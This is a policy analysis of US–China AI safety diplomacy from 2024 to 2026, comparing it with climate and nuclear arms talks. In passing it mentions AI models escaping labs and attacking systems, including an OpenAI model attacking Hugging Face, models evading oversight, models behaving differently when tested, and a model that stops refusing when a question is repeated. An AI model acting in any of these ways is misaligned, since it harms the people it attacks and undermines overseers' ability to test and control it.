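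Poorer countries want compensation for this, and rich ones have been slow to pay. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but reached the target two years late. In 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for countries that suffer climate damage. When a congressman asked Kerry the next year whether the United States would pay reparations, Kerry answered, "No, under no circumstances." China's status makes the dispute worse, because China now emits more than any other country, but the 1992 convention still classes it as a developing country with no duty to pay.

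Unlike in climate talks, American and Chinese officials can discuss what each country should do about AI next year without first agreeing on who is to blame for past harm. Nobody has suffered an AI catastrophe, and a model that OpenAI trained in 2020 did not use up anything that Chinese developers need to train models today.

In AI talks, the two countries argue about who may have the technology now. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules written by the United States alone. She also argued that a few technological powers should not govern AI as a closed club and that the Global South had to take part, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Her objection resembles an old complaint about climate talks, that countries which grew rich by burning fossil fuels tell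 others to burn less.

The US and China have even begun to quarrel over past conduct. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that came close to the best American ones in 2026, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had copied American models by training on their answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* by Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

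This dispute is younger than the one over emissions, but it may be harder to settle. Climate compensation is mostly money, and a rich country doesn't make itself less safe by paying for a sea wall in Bangladesh. In AI, China and many poorer countries want to be compensated with access to chips and models, which Washington withholds partly because it considers them dangerous in the wrong hands. American officials who refuse to sell chips believe they are protecting their country, so they will probably be harder to persuade than those who are protecting a budget by refusing to pay for past emissions.

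### Fear of the same people

Terrorists who used AI to make a pathogen would threaten both China and the United States. If both governments kept dangerous models away from terrorists, neither country would gain an advantage over the other. Climate change gives the two governments no such common enemy, because its causes include everyday activities like driving to work and heating a house.

Officials on both sides have said talks should help keep terrorists and other groups outside government from misusing AI. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the planned dialogue would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". According to Xiao, the chair's statement at the Shanghai AI conference in July called for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks that abuse AI. Xiao thinks this is the most promising subject to begin with.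 Sullivan puts terrorists first among the shared dangers.

Biology is the easiest case for cooperation, because no government can expect to aim an epidemic at its enemies and keep its own people safe, and few would admit to wanting that ability. Hacking is harder, because states do a lot of it themselves. American officials have accused Chinese government hackers of hiding in the networks of American power and water companies. Beijing denies this. The United States spies on Chinese networks too. An agreement to keep hacking tools from criminals would have to leave both governments free to use the same tools, and each would suspect the other of lending them to gangs.

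The two countries also disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 Washington removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, while Beijing still blames the group for attacks in China. A list of abilities AI models must not have, such as giving recipes for pathogens, would avoid this disagreement because those recipes are dangerous no matter who asks for them.

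Keeping capable models away from criminals would also require limits on open-weight releases, and most of the companies these would hurt are Chinese. Cai accepts the need for cooperation on cyberattacks and fraud but warns against using security as an excuse to restrict open models. Defenders use these models too. When OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with the help of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

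### Fear of losing control

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has anything to gain from an AI system that obeys nobody. The Chinese Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no organisation in China escapes its control, and it has no obvious reason to accept an AI system that does. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) suggests that self-preservation could bring the two governments together even where formal rules are unachievable. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) also starts from their common interest in survival.

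Xi asked countries in July 2026 to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to China's intelligence ministry, warned in an essay published during Trump's visit in May that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University included loss of control over AI agents among the risks the two countries should assess together. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said they should "check brakes before setting off".

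These statements were partly meant for foreigners, so what each country says about AI at home is probably better evidence. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards and company reports, but excluded international declarations. Researchers read each document line by line in its original language and labelled 430 passages by the risk or remedy they discussed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and discussed where their judgments differed.

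| Overlap | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; users who don't know what a system is doing | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions or that nobody can explain | Testing; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Limits on data or computing power; liability; disclosure; risk assessments; trial schemes |

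The strongest agreement was about ordinary product safety, which has little to do with catastrophe. The category of dangerous capabilities included loss of control. Concern about AI that copies itself or evades human oversight appeared in the Chinese documents but was far more common in the American ones. The two countries also had little in common on limiting computing power, which many proposals for a pause depend on.

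Even when American and Chinese documents mentioned the same danger, they could mean different things. American documents addressed whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon. A Chinese safety benchmark put hazardous chemicals in a category of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of a safety standard but removed the mention from a later draft.

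The study has limits, some of which Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge. They did not formally measure how consistently they labelled the passages. The American evidence also relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, so the study may overstate how much American officials worry about these risks now. Because the study ends in mid-2024, it misses the next two years, when Chinese leaders began to talk more openly about loss of control.

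### Is Beijing only performing?

Some American hawks think Chinese talk of AI safety is mostly a performance, meant to obtain American technology or slow American companies down. De la Bruyère and Picarsic, who expect China to sign agreements and then break them, come close to this view. The documents give it some support, since Chinese officials and companies wrote much less for domestic readers about losing control of AI than one might expect if their fear were sincere. Chinese companies' conduct also supports it, since a developer afraid of criminals using AI would probably not publish a capable hacking model that stops refusing when someone repeats the question.

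Beijing places real burdens on its AI companies, which must submit security assessments and file their algorithms with the government before offering many services to the public. These rules are mainly meant to control political speech, so they are poor evidence of concern about runaway AI. But they show that Chinese leaders will slow a product down when they care about what it might do. Officials who want chatbots to obey the Party could come to worry about more capable systems that no one can control.

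Chinese sceptics can make the same accusation against Washington. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The Trump administration has since issued orders on AI security, but Xiao observes that the administration discusses shared risks with China while expanding sanctions and export controls against it. A Chinese official could easily conclude that the Americans talk about safety to keep China behind.

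Chinese leaders probably worry about losing control of AI, but less than they worry about political stability and falling behind the United States. How much their sincerity matters depends on the deal. If Beijing helped to stop a bioterrorist only to improve its reputation, the attack would still fail. Sincerity matters far more in a pause on AI development, because a government that was only pretending to be afraid could gain by racing ahead in secret. Giving up an advantage would be a clearer sign of sincerity, for example if China kept one of its best models private because it was too dangerous to release.

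### Safety that pays at home

A costly emission cut usually leaves a country worse off unless others make cuts too. But a country can benefit from making its own AI safer even if others don't do the same. Suppose American and Chinese developers each run a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe that would devastate both countries. The chance of a catastrophe is then 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the Americans cut their own risk to 2 percent, the chance falls to about 12 percent, even if the Chinese change nothing.

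Each country gains less from making its own AI safer if its rival is very reckless, because safety depends heavily on the least careful developer. But the gain never disappears entirely, and preventing smaller failures adds to it. For example, a bank wants an AI agent that does not delete its records, regardless of where competing agents come from. Brundage and Werner argue that leading on safety could also make American AI more attractive to foreign buyers.

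Some emission cuts also bring the country making them benefits that outweigh the cost, which helped the US and China make their 2014 climate pledges. AI safety may offer more such measures, since developers and the people around them would be among the first victims of many accidents.

This advantage is weakest for the precautions that matter most in a race. Better security at a data centre helps its owner without giving a rival anything, but a six-month delay might let a rival overtake the owner. Ordinary customers also won't pay for protection against dangers they can't see. A company can sell a model that makes fewer mistakes, but it will find it much harder to charge extra for reducing the chance that a model two generations later deceives its developers.

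A government doesn't need an agreement to take a precaution that leaves its own country better off. Talks can still help by spreading methods and showing each side that the other is being careful, which is easier than persuading both to give something up.

### Which advantages last?

The advantages are listed here from the one that survives its objections best to the one that survives worst.

| Advantage | What survives | What does not |
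|---|---|---|
| Safe AI is worth having anyway | Security, testing and reliability, even with no agreement | Long delays that could cost a country its lead |
| Both fear criminals and terrorists | Keeping biological weapons out of reach | Easy agreement on hacking or open-weight models |
| Few parties matter | Control over who builds the most capable models first | Control after someone publishes them |
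| Both fear losing control | A common interest in avoiding it | Agreement on how likely it is or what to give up |
| Safety is cheap | Tests, incident reports and shared standards | A long pause |
| No quarrel over the past | No bill for a century of damage | Peace over access to chips and models |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Fear of losing control would move to the top if both governments came to think the danger was close, because it is the only item listed that could justify a long and expensive pause. For now, fear of terrorists gives both governments a clearer shared task. The small number of parties is a bigger advantage over climate talks than either fear, but that advantage could shrink within months if developers keep publishing models that nearly match the best.

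An agreement not to publish models that would substantially help someone make a pathogen would have the first three advantages. Each country would protect itself as well as the other, both already say they fear the people it would stop, and only a few developers would have to comply at first. China would have to accept limits on some open models, but the United States would not have to sell it any chips.

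## What kind of cooperation have the AI talks produced?

Since American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in 2024, their governments have produced a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and a plan for a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. They have not agreed to keep dangerous models unpublished or to limit AI development in any other way.

In November 2023, the same week as the Sunnylands climate statement, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Their officials did not meet until six months later.

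### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day Biden announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the conversation's drift from AI risks to politics and trade.

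The two sides issued no joint statement. Washington said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions in AI, chiefly the export controls on chips. Whatever its delegates demanded in private, Beijing's public statement complained about the restrictions without offering cooperation on safety in exchange for chips. The mismatch between the delegations may also have been more a symptom of the disagreement than its cause, since a government that mainly wants relief from export controls has little reason to send engineers.

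Six months after the Geneva meeting, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with producing it. Geneva may have helped, but the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

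According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two presidents negotiated over when and how to announce the policy, not whether to follow it. Neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each would keep the promise even if the other broke it. The 2014 climate announcement worked in much the same way, because China had its own reasons to burn less coal. Each side's own interest in keeping the nuclear promise also helps explain why neither asked for inspections. Inspections would have been nearly useless anyway, because a missile launched by a person looks exactly like one launched by software from the outside.

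The promise covers less than it may seem to, because AI could still strongly influence a president's decision. If an AI system warns that missiles are on their way and recommends firing back within eight minutes, the president still controls the decision, but perhaps only formally. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use there. Sun would also like Britain, France and Russia to join the Lima commitment. Britain and France have already made similar statements, so the main gain would be adding Russia.

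The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

### A dialogue among the trade negotiators

Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the official newspaper People's Daily described AI safety, alongside climate change, as a challenge that China and the United States shared. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, without saying what it would cover. Only Bessent described its purpose, which was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, or by about 10 July, but Beijing never confirmed that.

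The talks began in September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue, evidently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva, as part of the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

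This was an odd place to put the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander had wanted to keep export controls out of it, and Kimmel, the former diplomat, would leave them to the economic negotiators, who were now handling AI safety too. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, so the same few people could easily have ended up discussing both chip controls and AI safety. One advantage over Geneva is that Bessent and He are senior enough to get their presidents' attention.

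On 24 September, hours before his talks with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi then said beside him at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. By the end of the visit, their governments had agreed on a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes the White House's announcement of that agreement, which covers a dialogue on "risks and benefits", a next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the official Chinese account, gives the same three points in almost the same words.

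The two governments differ over what to call the subject. The White House said that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence, and China's foreign ministry told a reporter that it respected the American wording. The name matters little, but the White House seems to have mistaken politeness for agreement, which is a reason to be careful with claims that only one side reports.

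### What counts as an incident?

By 17 November, nearly two months after agreeing on the channel, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not defined an incident. A model that escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked an American hospital would surely be one. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are a much less clear case, because they matter to anyone who encrypts data but no model misbehaved.

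A country will sometimes want to report its own accident. Xiao Qian warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If a Chinese model started shutting down American power stations by mistake, Beijing would have good reason to tell Washington before it retaliated. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow in a similar way during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, he told the Soviets that the American aircraft flying towards it were going to investigate.

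But a country has little reason to report an accident that nobody abroad has noticed. If a developer caught an escaping model in time, reporting it would embarrass the developer and might reveal what the model could do. Such a report could also be the most useful kind, because the other country's developers might be about to make the same mistake. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking at an event in October, suggested starting with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public, and adding to it gradually instead of first negotiating what each side must disclose.

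The day before Trump and Xi's talks, Anthropic's Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with small agreements all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify those agreements, and then create a global alert system. The US and China have instead started with alerts. This is easier because neither has to accept limits on what it does, but it leaves them without a rule for when to send an alert.

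### Did they meet in November?

China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI globally (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

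People who follow the talks had modest hopes for the November round. Sheehan said at the Brookings event that it would be meaningful to make the talks a regular, structured dialogue and to find a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

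There seems to be no public report, in English or Chinese, that the round took place. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may be counting the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the round. But China's commerce ministry announced September's AI dialogue within days, so the silence this time makes it more likely that the round was delayed. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them another chance to set a date.

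### Bessent's word

News reports of the Shenzhen meeting gave quite different impressions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement without explaining what the guardrails were. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) emphasised the contrast between Trump, who warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi, who called for human control.

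Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He later narrowed the claim, saying both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

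Requiring humans to take part in "any" military decision is much stricter than requiring them to take part only in launching "major" operations. Suppose a general orders an offensive, and a drone then chooses and destroys a truck without human approval. That would break the first rule but not the second, because the general launched the offensive. Both militaries are investing heavily in autonomous weapons, so the narrower rule is easier to believe.

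The only evidence for either version is Bessent's word. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement, and Udinmwen observed a week later that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent may still be right, since the understanding would fit the Lima commitment and the Chinese army's official position that AI cannot replace commanders. But Xi often says that AI should remain under human control, and an American official who wanted good news from the summit could have mistaken a general remark for a promise about weapons.

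| Meeting | What both governments confirmed | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They had discussed AI | American concerns about Chinese misuse; Chinese objections to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing of importance |
| Beijing, May 2026 | They would start a dialogue | Its purpose and starting date (Bessent) |
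| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue would continue in November, and they would set up an incident channel | An agreement to say "super intelligence" (the White House) |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The presidents had discussed AI | An understanding on military decisions (Bessent) |

### Promises made in parallel

None of this obliges either country to do anything expensive, which Sheehan thinks is about right for now. His proposal, "AI safety in parallel", is that each government should make its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Each country would make the most important decisions itself. The talks would help by spreading good methods and giving each side some idea of the other's precautions, and binding agreements would be an added benefit.

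The Paris Agreement works similarly, since each country chooses its own target. These targets can do a lot of good even when some countries drop out, because every tonne of emissions the others avoid still reduces warming. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries met their current pledges, and that the American withdrawal from Paris would cancel about 0.1°C of the recent progress. That is a real loss, but other countries' pledges keep nearly all their value.

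The benefits of AI safety pledges don't simply add up, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a testing programme would lower the risk from American developers by 2 percentage points, and Washington will pay for it only if the total risk falls by at least 1.5 points. If Chinese developers run a 10 percent risk, the programme lowers the total by 1.8 points (2 × 0.9), so Washington pays. If they run a 50 percent risk, Washington doesn't pay, because a Chinese catastrophe would happen half the time anyway and the programme would lower the total by only 1 point (2 × 0.5).

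The two tracks are not completely parallel. A government has more reason to be careful if it learns that its rival is careful, which supports Sheehan's case for talking, but it might give up some precautions if it learns that its rival is reckless. Sheehan expects leaders who know nothing about the other side's safety work to assume the worst. If he is right, more information would usually help.

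Parallel safety would probably do more to prevent risks that laboratories take out of ignorance than risks they take knowingly to compete. If a Chinese laboratory runs dangerous experiments because nobody there knows how to test for the danger, an American who explains the test makes both countries safer. But the explanation won't stop a laboratory that knows the danger and goes ahead because it is afraid of losing the race. Sheehan admits that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

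US–China cooperation on AI also lacks some of the Paris Agreement's requirements. Countries in that agreement have their progress reports reviewed, and every five years they must publish a new target that is meant to go further than the last. Neither Washington nor Beijing has given the other a written AI target with a date, such as a promise that by the end of 2027 no developer will release a model without testing whether it can help make a pathogen.

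Sheehan relies on a more informal check. Americans can't just take Chinese officials at their word when they say they take a risk "very seriously", but a long conversation often shows whether they have thought about it. For example, some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. If an American asked how Chinese testers deal with this, a vague answer could suggest that they hadn't thought much about it. Such a conversation can show how well the Chinese understand the problem, but not whether they would act on it.

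### Rival designs

MacCarthy and Schonander borrow Sheehan's idea of parallel action but want an even narrower dialogue. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to compare methods for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple power grids or other vital systems. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips, limits on open-weight models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and they don't want the talks to aim for shared norms or a treaty. Red lines could come later, once the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust.

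Sheehan opposes bargaining for another reason. He thinks safety needs constant effort from people who care about it, so a half-hearted concession would not work. He also thinks the Americans should walk away if China only wants looser chip controls. His argument is convincing for research and testing, which people can easily do badly on purpose. It is much less convincing for simple physical limits, because a data centre that has been switched off cannot train models even if its owner does not believe in AI safety.

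MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, as hoping the talks will produce agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He would also tighten export controls to preserve the largest possible American lead, while keeping those controls out of the AI talks. This would be an excellent outcome for Washington, but China would have to accept limits on its AI and lose access to more chips in return for modest American restraint. Beijing might agree if it were very frightened of AI, but probably not otherwise.

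The analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments prepare for crises by defining red lines for AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models, and the use of AI by terrorists and other outside groups. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase of talks. By the end of September, the governments had agreed on the incident channel the plan would need, but not on any red lines.

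Nuclear-style arms control would go further than any of these. The Soviet Union and the United States opened talks on limiting their nuclear missiles in November 1969, and in May 1972 they agreed to freeze the number of launchers on each side. Each side used satellites to count the other's launchers. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a limit on chips or on the largest training runs. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage, and he replied, "The short answer is no." He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

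The designs rest on different assumptions about trust, checking and chips. Some of the entries below are inferences from what each design would need in order to work.

| Design | Trust | Checking | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety in parallel (Sheehan) | Confidence that the other side understands the risks | Judging officials by what they know | Never a reward for safety |
| Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Very little at first | None, because nobody promises anything | Off the agenda |
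| Mutual constraints (McGuire) | Little, if each side can detect cheating | Whether each side keeps to its limits | Controls tighten separately |
| Crisis management (Triolo) | Enough to believe an urgent message | Who crossed a red line, and whether on purpose | Not essential |
| Arms control | Little, if inspections work | Chips, data centres and training runs | At the centre |

The forms of cooperation that require the least from the two countries would also do the least to restrain one determined to race ahead on AI. A technical exchange could begin almost immediately, but a government could attend every session while its developers went as fast as they liked. Arms control might stop them, but the two countries would have to settle their dispute over chips and develop much better ways to verify compliance.

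The two governments could try the designs one after another. Officials who have spent a year comparing tests would find it easier to write a red line, because they would already agree on what the tests measure. MacCarthy and Schonander expect a slow process like this. It may take too long, since the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027.

### Closer to a hotline than to Paris

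The AI talks resemble climate diplomacy in some ways. The two governments plan to exchange methods, and neither has made its own safety work depend on the other's. Climate cooperation began similarly, with a working group set up in April 2013 that started on practical subjects such as heavy trucks, electricity grids and emissions data. The two presidents announced their national targets 19 months later. On the same timetable, the AI talks would produce their first national pledges in the spring of 2028.

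But the two governments' written commitments look more like early arms control. They have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and to tell each other about AI incidents. In September, their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to another Xinhua bulletin, *Urgent* (2026). These are all ways to keep an accident or misunderstanding from turning into a war. None of them is a promise about how safely either country will develop AI, which would be the equivalent of a climate target.

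The United States and the Soviet Union began in a similar way, setting up their hotline in 1963. In 1971, they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war, and about unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems. They did not limit their missiles until 1972, nine years after the hotline.

The US–Soviet agreements of 1963 and 1971 were much more precise than anything the AI talks have made public. The 1963 memorandum routed the hotline through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. The 1971 agreement described the events that required a message. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit had produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups could help stop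 disputes from escalating.

If the United States and China each named an office and agreed on a list of incidents to report, their channel would be roughly as developed as the American and Soviet arrangements were in 1971. Neither country would have to give up any chips or AI models to do this.
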